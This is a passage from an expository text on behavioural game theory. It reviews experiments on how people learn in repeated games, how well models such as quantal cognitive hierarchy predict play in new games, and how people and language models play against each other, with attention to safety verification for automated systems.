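Nagel and Tang scored several models by their squared prediction errors, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). Equilibrium scored 1.99, fictitious play 1.32, random choice 0.86, quantal response equilibrium 0.79 and the best reinforcement model 0.56. This method penalizes fictitious play heavily because the model predicts a single action each round, and a near miss scores as badly as any other wrong prediction. The reinforcement model did no better than each person's own average over the 100 rounds, which scored 0.54 but can be calculated only after the last round. Much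 of the model's success may come from predicting that people will keep doing what they already do.

### Learning to cooperate, then to defect

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. If the same pair plays a known number of rounds, backward induction from the last round rules out cooperation in every round.

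Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 students play 25 games of ten rounds each, with a new opponent for each game. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs a round and mutual defection paid 10. If only one player defected, the defector got 145 and the other player lost 50. The students first learned to cooperate, which took about a dozen games, and only then learned to defect near the end of each game. The average round in which they intended to start defecting moved from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. In game 25, the average was 5.5 in one group of six and 9.0 in another.

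Selten and Stoecker explain the drift with a rule much like the one the centipede players followed. People whose opponent defected first, or at the same time, may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. People who defected first may wait one round longer, because they don't know how long the opponent would have kept cooperating. Only 21 of 585 responses went in a direction the rule excludes. Selten and Stoecker could not tell whether the drift would ever reach round 1.

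Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether defection moves earlier. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five of them and found that the average combined two kinds of learning with opposite effects. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on a *threshold strategy*, cooperating until a planned round or until the other player defects, and defecting from then on. This removes many early defections, so people look more cooperative. But the planned round also moves earlier, because the best response to someone who will start defecting in round 5 is to start in round 4.

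Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 20 to 30 games per person, using two sets of payoffs and games of four or eight rounds. To compare the incentives, set the payoff for mutual defection to 0 and for mutual cooperation to 1. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, ℓ the loss from cooperating against a defector, and H the number of rounds. Someone choosing between defecting throughout and cooperating until the other player defects should cooperate if the chance that the other player does the same is above

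ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g).

| Game | Chance needed | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy payoffs, 8 rounds | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |
| Easy payoffs, 4 rounds | 42% | Mostly between 40% and 60% |
| Difficult payoffs, 8 rounds | 39% | Mostly between 40% and 60% |
| Difficult payoffs, 4 rounds | 85% | Fell to about 20% |

Cooperating in the middle two games requires nearly the same confidence in the other player, and people cooperated about equally often in them, though the longer one takes twice as many steps of backward induction. So people seem to cooperate more in longer games because there is more to gain, and the extra reasoning seems to matter little.

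In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came one round earlier with every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues' simulations suggest that complete unravelling would take far longer than the 70 or so games this pace implies. They fitted a belief-learning model to each person and ran it for 1,000 games, after which first-round cooperation was still above 80%, though falling slowly. The speed of learning depended mainly on the payoffs, since with the difficult payoffs, cooperation among the same simulated people fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

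### Twenty days of the same dilemma

Simulating 1,000 games cannot replace observing people who play for weeks. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play 20 ten-round games a day for 20 consecutive weekdays. Ninety-four people completed the experiment and played about 375 games each.

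Defection moved earlier in the game for roughly a week, but from day 7 on, Mao and colleagues could detect no further change from one day to the next. Most people had learned to defect in the last few rounds. But 36 of the 94 kept cooperating until their partner defected in at least 80% of their games, even though they earned less than the others every day from the second onwards. Because of them, it was worthwhile for selfish players to cooperate until about round 8. In a simulation, having more than roughly 10% of such people was enough to keep defection from moving all the way back to the first round.

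Embrey and colleagues found that removing the most cooperative people from their simulations made only a limited difference. The two studies had different populations, and Mao and colleagues' players could work out that they would keep meeting the same people, which may have encouraged them to cooperate. I give more weight to the observed 20 days than to either simulation. Those days show that people can settle, after well over 100 games, into a stable pattern that is not the equilibrium for players who want only money. Thirty games would have been too few to see where play was heading.

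### When the equilibrium is to be unpredictable

Equilibrium play is harder to learn in games like matching pennies, whose only equilibrium is mixed, because players who are indifferent between their actions have no incentive to keep to the equilibrium probabilities.

Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, collected every experiment they could find in which people spent at least 100 rounds playing a game whose only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. They predicted play in each experiment using learning models with parameters estimated from the others. Even a reinforcement model with one parameter predicted play better than equilibrium did.

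In a larger test, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compared five theories of where play would settle. Each of the 864 participants played one of 12 games for 200 rounds, in groups of eight with random matching. Two of the theories were Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium. In *action-sampling* equilibrium, players best-respond to a small sample of what opponents have done. In *payoff-sampling* equilibrium, they compare small samples of what each of their own actions has earned. In *impulse balance* equilibrium, players are pulled towards an action when they miss payoffs by not choosing it, with losses counting extra, and play settles where the pulls towards the two actions are equal.

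Brunner, Camerer and Goeree disputed this ranking in a comment on *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*. They corrected some errors in the calculations and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fitted worst, while the other four theories did about equally well. They also pointed out that only impulse balance had loss aversion built in, and that the other three beat it on data from earlier experiments once loss aversion was added to them. In their reply, *Stationary concepts for experimental 2 X 2 games*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg still ranked the two sampling theories above quantal response equilibrium. Neither side defended Nash equilibrium, so a verifier who takes the three-car crossing's collision rate of one in 500 from the mixed equilibrium is relying on the least accurate of the five theories, even for drivers with 200 rounds of practice.

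Some mixed equilibria are also unstable, meaning that learners who start near one move away from it. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins tested this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that has a fourth action called Dumb. In equilibrium, players choose Dumb half the time whether the payoffs make the equilibrium stable or unstable. In the unstable game with high payoffs, people chose Dumb less often and played further from equilibrium than in the other treatments. They still chose Dumb some of the time, although under the learning theory they should have stopped completely.

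### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Professional athletes have far more practice than subjects in laboratory experiments. A tennis player who serves to an opponent's left or right is playing something like matching pennies. In equilibrium, serves to each side must win equally often, since otherwise the server should use the better side more. The order of left and right must also be random, so that the receiver can't exploit a pattern.

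Mark Walker and John Wooders examined ten championship matches in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001). Servers won about as often when serving to one side as to the other, but they switched sides too often for their choices to be random. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalty kicks in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003) and found equal success rates across sides and no pattern in the order of choices. This is the best evidence that people can learn a mixed equilibrium.

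Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij then brought Spanish professional footballers into the laboratory to play abstract games of the same kind. In 2008 they reported that the professionals played close to equilibrium and that students did not. Wooders reanalysed the data in 2010 and found that professionals who chose an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to choose it too rarely in the second, so their overall frequencies were closer to equilibrium than their frequencies within each half. By this and other measures, the students were closer to equilibrium. In the same year, Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested poker players, bridge players and American professional footballers in the laboratory, and none of the groups played close to equilibrium.

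Palacios-Huerta and Volij had also disagreed with Levitt and List about chess players in the centipede game, where Levitt and List's results again suggest that skill transfers poorly. A penalty taker has practised one game for years, with a clear result after every kick. That experience doesn't justify assuming that they play an equilibrium in an unfamiliar game, let alone that an ordinary driver does.

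### A limit on learning rules

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no learning rule in a large class reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The rules in this class are *uncoupled*, which means that the way a player adjusts depends on the player's own payoffs and on everyone's behaviour, but not on the other players' payoffs. Nearly every realistic rule is uncoupled, because we can see what other people do more easily than what they want. The theorem covers smooth uncoupled rules in which the current strategies determine how each player's strategy changes.

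One example has three players in a ring, each with two actions. Each player wants to choose differently from the next, and the only equilibrium is for all three to choose each action with equal probability. Suppose an uncoupled rule always led to equilibrium.

1. A small change to player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium to one in which player 1 chooses the first action with probability 0.51, say, while players 2 and 3 stay at 0.5.
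2. The rule must come to rest at this new equilibrium, so player 1 stays at 0.51 when the others are at 0.5.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and the rule ignores player 3's payoffs. So in the original game too, player 1 stays at 0.51 when the others are at 0.5, although the equilibrium there is 0.5.
4. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3. Nobody who strays from equilibrium has any tendency to return while the others stay put.

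The matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts, which they would need for the equilibrium to be stable in the sense the theorem requires.

The theorem still allows learning rules to reach equilibrium in particular families of games. Hart and Mas-Colell's examples include two-person zero-sum games and games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. Rules that experiment at random can also succeed more widely. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, describe one that finds a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises, whenever the game has one. Players repeat their action if nobody changed in the last two rounds and they are already best-responding, and otherwise choose at random. At the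 three-car crossing, drivers who choose by coin toss crash three times in eight, so this rule would be far too dangerous a way to find an equilibrium there.

*Towards a taxonomy* (2021) finds that learners following the EWA model in different two-player games may reach a Nash equilibrium, settle somewhere else, cycle forever or behave chaotically.

Some uncoupled rules reliably reach a weaker target, *correlated equilibrium*. A referee could draw a combination of actions at random and tell each player only their own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. For example, if a traffic light gives green to car 2 half the time and to cars 1 and 3 the other half, every driver does best to follow it when the others do.

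Players can approach correlated equilibrium without a traffic light by responding to regret. They look back at all the rounds in which they chose their current action and work out how much more another action would have earned. They then switch to that action with a probability proportional to the average gain they missed. If everyone does this, the long-run frequencies of the combinations of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. This result concerns long-run averages, so it doesn't establish a property such as G ¬crash, which covers every crossing, including those at which the drivers are still learning.

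### What a driver can learn from not crashing

A verifier who assumes equilibrium play because people learn it through experience has to show that the people in the system repeat the game many times and see what their other options would have earned. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, learning took over 100 games. A driver who always yields to automated cars never finds out whether the cars would have stopped, so a wrong belief about them can last indefinitely.

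Learning from experience works worst for rare dangers, because most people's experience misleads them. Suppose driver 2 at the crossing knows that car 1 will yield, and car 3 fails to yield 3% of the time. Going is then worth about −25 on average and yielding about −10, so the driver should yield. But a driver who goes ten times in a row has a 74% chance of getting through safely every time. In a reinforcement model, each success strengthens the habit of going, and a belief learner who has seen no failures may conclude that there are none. *The Neuroscience and Psychophysiology of Experience-Based Decisions*, by Yechiam and Aharon, describes a general finding that people give too little weight to unlikely events when they learn about them from experience, and too much when they read a description of the odds. A warning may therefore be more effective than practice when the danger is rare.

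The opponent also has to stay the same long enough for people to learn. When a manufacturer updates an automated car's software, drivers who had adapted to the old version face a new opponent and may have to start learning again. Even a short break can undo some of the learning. The players in Mao and colleagues' experiment met the same people in the same game every weekday, yet cooperation in round 9 was about 17 percentage points higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before. If a safety case relies on people having learned, its evidence should be collected after the latest update and include people's first encounters with the new version.

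## Predicting play in games not seen before

Experimenters usually fit a model's parameters to the game it is meant to explain. A verifier can rarely do this, because the system may not have users yet. The verifier has to fit the model to games that people have already played, then rely on its predictions for a new one.

### Training games and test games

To test how well this works, researchers split their games into two groups. They fit the parameters to people's choices in the *training games* and score the resulting predictions on the *test games*. They usually repeat this with different splits and average the scores, a procedure called *cross-validation*.

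Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, applied it to ten earlier experiments, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices in total. Within a dataset, a model ranked the same on the training and test games only 45% of the time. One model ranked fifth on the training games and fourteenth on the test games.

Nash equilibrium was hard to score because, in 82% of the games, at least one player took an action that has zero probability in every equilibrium, which makes the probability of the data zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that players choose at random with some fixed probability, and the best-fitting value was well over half.

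Models based on quantal response and those based on limited steps of reasoning each did better on about half of the datasets, and a model that combined the two ideas did best overall. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend a simple combination called *quantal cognitive hierarchy*, which adds quantal response to the cognitive hierarchy model. They estimate its two parameters at 1.12 for the average number of steps and 0.20 for the precision when payoffs are in US cents. In the fitted model, about a third of players are at level 0 and choose at random.

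With these settings, the model predicts that 84% of row players will choose Top in the 320-cent matching pennies game, because the third at level 0 toss a coin and practically all the others choose Top for its bigger prize. It predicts that only 65% of column players will choose Right, because those at level 1 see no difference between Left and Right and toss a coin, as those at level 0 do. Among the students, 96% of row players chose Top and 84% of column players chose Right. The model's prediction for Right was therefore 19 percentage points too low, even though the model does well on average.

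### Completeness

An error rate is hard to interpret by itself. If half the people who play a game choose one action and half choose another, no model that sees only the payoffs can predict individual choices better than a coin toss. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore measure how much of the achievable improvement over random prediction a model delivers:

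completeness = (random error − model's error) / (random error − lowest achievable error)

The lowest achievable error can be estimated by predicting the most common action in each game. In a set of three-action games without dominated actions, random prediction was wrong 66% of the time, the cognitive hierarchy model 49% and the best possible prediction 41%. The model's completeness, its share of the possible improvement over random prediction, was therefore 0.17 / 0.25, or 68%.

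The same model scored 97% on games in which the level-1 action was much better than the alternatives against a random opponent. A completeness score therefore depends on the set of games as well as the model, so a verifier can't assume it holds for a different kind of game. Even with 97% completeness, the model predicted the wrong action 28% of the time.

A high score may also reflect a flexible theory whose parameters happened to suit the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter version of the score that also counts the poor predictions a theory would make with other parameter values. This version is closer to what a verifier faces with no data from the game at hand.

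### 2,416 small games

Researchers had often chosen the games in these older datasets to make a particular point. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used computer-generated games instead. Each game had two players, two actions per player, and payoffs between 1 and 50 points. The study excluded games with no pure equilibrium and limited the number with a dominant action, which would otherwise have made up most of the set. This left 1,208 games, or 2,416 counting each player's side separately.

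Zhu and colleagues recruited 4,900 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific, and 4,673 finished. Each played 20 different games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback between games. They made 93,460 decisions, or about 39 for each side of a game. Each participant earned $2 plus one cent per point in one randomly chosen game.

One example shows how the models differ. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

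| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

The row player chooses B in every Nash equilibrium. A level-1 row player, who expects C and D to be equally likely, values A at 23.5 and B at 24.5. If their choices are somewhat noisy, level-1 players split almost evenly between A and B, and if they dislike risk they may prefer A, whose payoffs are closer together. A level-2 row player expects the opponent to see that C is better, so they choose B and expect to earn 34 points.

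To estimate the lowest achievable error, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network, a flexible statistical model with no game theory built in, to predict choices directly from the payoffs. The table shows how close the other models came to the network's error. It also gives the typical gap between the predicted and actual percentages of people choosing an action, calculated from the squared errors in the study's 2024 preprint.

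| Model | Completeness | Typical miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0% | 30 |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | 40 |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% | 15 |
| Level 2 with noise, risk aversion and beliefs about others' noise | 86% | 13 |
| Level 1 with risk aversion, precision varies by game | 91% | 12 |
| Level 2 with risk aversion, own and expected precision vary by game | 96% | 10 |
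| As above, with the mix of levels also varying | 97% | 10 |
| Neural network | 100% | 9 |

Nash equilibrium's predictions were further off than those of random choice because it usually predicts that everyone will choose the same action, which produces a large error when they don't. Its completeness score in the preprint is positive only because the score is based on how well predictions track differences between games. Measured by squared error, its completeness would be negative. Even a perfect model would miss by six or seven points because 39 decisions are a small sample, so there was little room to improve on the neural network.

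A simple model with one step of reasoning, noise and risk aversion predicted play surprisingly well. Zhu and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap in accuracy by letting people's precision vary from game to game. In the models with varying parameters, small neural networks set the parameters for each game from its payoffs, but the game-theoretic formulas stay the same. Variation in people's own precision mattered more than variation in the precision they expected of others.

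People also acted as if their opponents were much less precise than themselves, with an average precision of 1.09 for others and 9.28 for their own choices. Wright and Leyton-Brown had found a similar gap and suspected that it was partly an artefact, because a level-2 player who expects some opponents to choose at random behaves much like one who expects every opponent to be very noisy.

### What makes a game hard

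If precision varies between games, a verifier needs to know what it depends on. Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that predicted the precision their level-2 model had estimated for each game. They combined these features into an index of game complexity, which anyone can calculate from a payoff table.

Two features had by far the most weight. Games were easier if they had an equilibrium that gave both players their highest possible payoff, and harder if the player's own highest payoff was larger than the opponent's. Games were also harder if they took more steps of reasoning to solve, if payoffs varied more, or if comparing the two actions involved larger trade-offs. In the example above, B is 17 points better against C and A is 15 points better against D, so the average difference is 16. The two actions' average payoffs differ by 1, so the trade-off in the index is 16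 − 1 = 15. If one action were dominant, the trade-off would be zero.

Zhu and colleagues tested the index in a second, preregistered experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people. After each choice, people reported how certain they were that it was their best decision. In games with a higher index, people took longer, felt less certain and responded less to differences in expected payoff. The index correlated modestly with response time (0.23) and uncertainty (0.24). Models fitted to the first experiment predicted choices in the second about as well as they had predicted the first experiment's test games.

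The index is better as a warning sign than as a way to set precision. According to the preprint, it explains only a third of the variation in estimated precision. Two of its seven features also had the opposite effect from what Zhu and colleagues expected. For example, a larger maximum payoff made a game harder rather than easier.

### Can a neural network replace iterated reasoning?

The network in Zhu and colleagues' study predicted play best when it had no explicit levels of reasoning. Earlier work on a network called GameNet had already raised the question of whether such levels are needed.

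GameNet grew out of attempts to improve level 0. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argued that level-0 players need not choose at random. Without predicting what anyone else will do, they may follow quite sophisticated rules, such as looking for the largest possible payoff or the fairest outcome. In the same year, Jason Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown built GameNet, which learned its level-0 behaviour from data and added levels at which players reason about each other. It predicted best without the added levels.

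d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, showed why this conclusion doesn't follow. They proved that GameNet's supposedly non-strategic part can find the opponent's largest payoff, assume that the opponent will go for it, discard its own payoffs from every other case and choose the best of what remains. This is strategic reasoning, so GameNet may have had no need for the added levels because it had learned to do their work.

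Their own network, ElementaryNet, cannot predict the opponent's choice and respond to it, because it first combines the two players' payoffs for each outcome into a single number, such as their sum. In the example game, the outcomes with payoffs (17, 20) and (30, 7) both become 37, which loses the information that the opponent prefers the first.

d'Eon and colleagues tested both networks on 366 games from 12 studies. Without added levels of reasoning, ElementaryNet did worse than the two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy. With them, it predicted as well as GameNet. This is good evidence that models need some reasoning about others to predict what people do.

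It is much less clear how many people do such reasoning. The estimated share of people at level 0 was over 70% when ElementaryNet described level-0 behaviour, but only 33% when level-0 players were assumed to choose at random. The number of levels is uncertain too. An earlier version of the paper from 2025 found that allowing two or three levels instead of one made ElementaryNet's predictions substantially worse, whereas the final version found only small differences. A verifier shouldn't treat the estimated share of people at each level as a measured fact, even if the model predicts well.

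### From small games to a road junction

Unlike Zhu and colleagues' games, the three-car crossing has three players and losses of up to 1,000. Their participants could only gain money, at most 50 cents. Drivers meet the same kind of situation repeatedly, while the participants played each game once. The data also exclude games with no pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies. The second experiment used the same method to generate games and the same online platform, so it tested new games of the same kind.

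Simple theories may generalize better than neural networks. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) predicts that economic models will be less accurate than flexible machine learning but will carry over better to new settings. Zhu and colleagues' network takes exactly eight payoffs as input, so it cannot make a prediction for three cars. Quantal cognitive hierarchy can make one, though nobody has shown that it would be accurate.

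Manning and Horton (2026) explain in *General Social Agents* that no statistical method can ensure accuracy in an arbitrary new setting without a correct causal model. But researchers can define a family of games in advance, test a random sample and draw conclusions about the average over the family. Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games and had 4,500 people play 1,500 of them. In the average game, language models instructed to reason at different levels assigned 1.38 times as much probability to the actions people took as Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did. Equilibrium apparently predicted slightly better than the cognitive hierarchy model in this family, so the ranking of theories can depend on the games tested.

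Verifiers could define such a family of traffic situations, but they would also need data on individuals, because Zhu and colleagues' models predict the share of people who choose an action. If drivers at a junction choose to go in 10% of cases, each driver may go 10% of the time, or one driver in ten may always go. Over ten crossings, 65% of drivers would go at least once in the first case and 10% in the second.

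### Average accuracy and rare actions

A low average error can hide a large error in one game. The best of Zhu and colleagues' game-theoretic models had an average squared error of 0.0096 in the preprint. A model would have the same average if it predicted play perfectly in 99 games out of 100 and missed by 98 percentage points in the other. The average therefore can't show whether a model predicts play well in the game at the junction.

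Small errors in every game can matter just as much. Suppose 1% of drivers take a dangerous action and the model predicts that none will. The squared error is 0.0001, about a hundredth of the model's average squared error, but over a million crossings drivers would take 10,000 dangerous actions that the model did not predict.

The scores that researchers prefer tend to play down the mistake of giving zero probability to an action that people sometimes take. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 1, 19 and 80 people out of 100 choose three actions. One model predicts 0%, 20% and 80%, and another predicts that everyone will choose the second action. A score based on the probability of the data gives both models an infinite error, because each gives zero probability to an action that someone chose. The paper recommends squared error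 partly because it scores the first model as far better. Squared error makes sense for comparing theories, but the infinite error is a more useful warning for a safety proof, because a proof that relied on either model would have excluded something that people do.

Giving every action some probability doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of a rare action then depends mostly on the model's formula. Suppose one of two actions is dominated, always costing a dollar more than the other. Quantal response with a precision of 0.20 for each cent of payoff predicts that about two people in a billion will choose it. Quantal cognitive hierarchy with the same precision predicts 16%, because a third of its players choose either action with equal probability, whatever the cost. At the crossing, it predicts that one driver in nine will reverse away from the junction.

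Only a large amount of data on the rare action itself can settle which figure is closer. If none of 39 people chooses an action, its true probability could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show the probability is below one in 10,000, about 30,000 people would have to play the same game without anyone choosing the action. That is nearly a third of all the decisions Zhu and colleagues collected, and the result would hold only for that game and for people like those who played it.

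## How people play against machines

In almost all of the experiments so far, people played against other people. But a verifier often needs to know how people will act towards an AI system, such as an automated car or a bidding program. In standard game theory, it makes no difference whether the opponent is a person or a machine, as long as its payoffs and strategy are the same. In practice, people may play differently against a machine because they expect it to behave differently (beliefs) or because they care less about how it fares (motives).

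### Guessing against two chatbots

People adjust their play to how skilled they think their human opponents are, as the students matched with chess players did in the centipede game. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (*Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, 2012) found the same in the beauty contest with p = 2/3, where people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

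In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) tested whether people also treat language models as skilled opponents. In April 2024, 72 students played a three-player contest with p = 2/3 and a £3 prize. Each student chose one number against two other students and later another against ChatGPT and Claude, with no feedback in between.

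The average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of the students chose lower numbers against the models, by 18 points on average, and 38% chose higher numbers, by 7 points. Much of the fall came from students who chose the equilibrium number, 0, whose share rose from 4% to 15%. Barak and Costa-Gomes classed students as strong reasoners if they had found the dominant choice of 0 in a two-player contest and could best-respond to both known choices and their own predictions. About a third of the strong reasoners chose 0 against the models, compared with about a tenth of the rest.

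Eleven students chose 0 against the models. Six of them said the models could work out the equilibrium, for instance because the models had seen similar tasks before. Four expected the models to cooperate by also choosing 0, so that everyone would share the prize.

In fact, the versions tested, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both chose 50. The students' mistake did not hurt their chances of winning, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. If a student chooses 0, for example, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A student who chose 0 because they expected the models to reason well would have won, and the win would have seemed to confirm the theory.

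This is evidence about what people expected of language models in 2024, and we can learn little from it about how current models play. It is also weaker than the averages suggest. Every student played against people before playing against the models, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the models only because they had thought about the game for longer. In one session, the contest against people was the very first task. Without that session, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant, although zeros are still three times as common against the models.

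### What people read about their opponent

In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) separated the effect of how an opponent is described from that of how it plays. In their auction, two players compete for 100 points by raising the bid in steps of 5. Both pay their own final bid, but only the higher bidder wins the points. A player who has bid 95 against a bid of 100 loses 95 by conceding, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning, so bidding can climb past the value of the prize.

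The 1,395 participants, recruited online in the UK, each played 30 rounds against a single opponent. Some faced another person, and others faced one of two neural networks trained on human bidding. One network was trained to imitate people and the other to favour the choices that had earned more. Any description participants read of their opponent was true, but some descriptions were vague or named two possible opponents. Ferraz and Houf could therefore compare people who faced the same kind of opponent but had read different things about it. The median final price was 56 points when participants faced a person and read no description.

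| Opponent named as certain or possible | Effect on the median price |
|---|---|
| A human | +6.7 points |
| "AI trained to play optimally" | −8.8 points |
| "AI trained to imitate humans" | No detectable effect |
| "An AI" | No detectable effect |

The first two descriptions mainly changed how often people raised their own bid while already ahead. Ferraz and Houf suggest that a human rival may make people more competitive, while competing against an optimal machine may seem futile, but their data can't show whether this explanation is right. They also ran each condition in a separate session, so other differences between sessions could have contributed to the change.

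How the opponent actually played also mattered. Two people sometimes settled into taking turns winning at low prices. Both players made a profit in 15% of human pairs, but in only 5% of pairs with a neural network. The networks had learned from human pairs who rarely took turns in this way, so machines in general may do better.

The EU's AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't specify how to describe the system. If a safety case relies on tests of how people behave, the testers should give participants the same description that users will read.

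### Prisoner's dilemmas with a language model

People may predict a machine's behaviour correctly and still treat it differently from a person. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews experiments in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Psychologists call this the *machine penalty*. *Integrating machine behavior into human subject experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2025) cites later work that found the penalty only in Western countries. Where the penalty exists, knowing that a person has correct beliefs about the machine is not enough to predict how that person will play, because their real payoffs depend on whether the other player is human.

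Engel and colleagues had 304 students in Cologne each play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 moved first in every round. With neutral instructions, 41% of the students defected in the first round. GPT-4 tended to defect in return, and these defectors earned about 40% less over the whole game than those who started by cooperating. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but Engel and colleagues conclude that many people did not foresee that the machine would punish them.

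Anwar and Georgalos ran an experiment in 2026 with 234 students, most of whom played against GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. Students cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to it, 84% when they could chat before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. Once students could talk, there was no sign that they cooperated less with a machine than with a person. Those who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model, though the gap was not significant in the last three games.

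The model nearly always cooperated in the first round, with or without chat. After that it mostly copied its partner's last move, a strategy called *tit-for-tat*. Over an average game of five rounds, someone who always cooperates with such a partner earns 150 points. Someone who always defects earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, for a total of 105. Even so, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of the students who couldn't chat always defected, while almost none of those who could chat did.

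Students who chatted every round also seem to have been less guarded with the model than with a person. An estimated 40% cooperated with it unconditionally, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. The most common strategy with a human was tit-for-tat, which nobody appeared to use against the model. These estimates are rough because the model rarely defected, and until a partner defects, a student who would retaliate looks the same as one who wouldn't.

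If the estimates are right, much of this cooperation was not an equilibrium. Against someone who always cooperates, GPT-5.2 could have earned 37 points a round by defecting, compared with 30 by cooperating. The students were relying on GPT-5.2 not to defect, but a later model trained to maximise its earnings might do so.

### Where language models depart from human play

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models as simulated subjects. This works only if the models play as people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) tabulates 15 studies and finds that language models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. In another, GPT-4 did worse than people in a game where both players want to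 coordinate but prefer different outcomes, much like the drivers at the three-car crossing.

No simple correction would make the models play like people. The models cooperate more than people do in a prisoner's dilemma, which puts them further from equilibrium, but they guess lower in the beauty contest, which puts them closer to it. Many of the models in the table are also several generations old.

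Newer models still differ from people. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models play rock-paper-scissors against the same simple bots that 411 people had already played in 300-round games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and recognised the bots' patterns sooner. The smaller GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its performance declined as the game went on.

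Wang and colleagues then searched automatically for short formulas, written as computer code, that predicted each player's moves. The formula for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The formulas for the three stronger models also track which move the opponent tends to play after each of its own moves. If a bot cycles from rock to paper to scissors, each move makes up a third of the count, so the count alone can't predict the next move, but the record of which move follows which can. People can still learn to beat such a bot, because their formula also records which moves have worked in which situations. Even with its parameters re-estimated, the formula for people predicted the language models' moves less well than the models' own formulas did, and the models' formulas likewise predicted people's moves less well than the formula for people did.

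Some models also fail to adjust as a game goes on. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) used a game where four players each get 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so players lose 0.6 tokens for each one they contribute. People typically contribute about half at first and less as the rounds pass. Qwen 2.5 models kept their contributions steady or raised them, and did not cut them in an announced last round. Teo concludes that such models adopt a level of reasoning based on the type of game and don't change it as they play. However, the largest of these models had only 32 billion parameters, and Teo cites a comparison of 25 other models that did switch to defecting in a known last round.

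In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) found more flexibility in four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They designed games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action. In one, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other also gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. If level 0 asks for 70, level 1 asks for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

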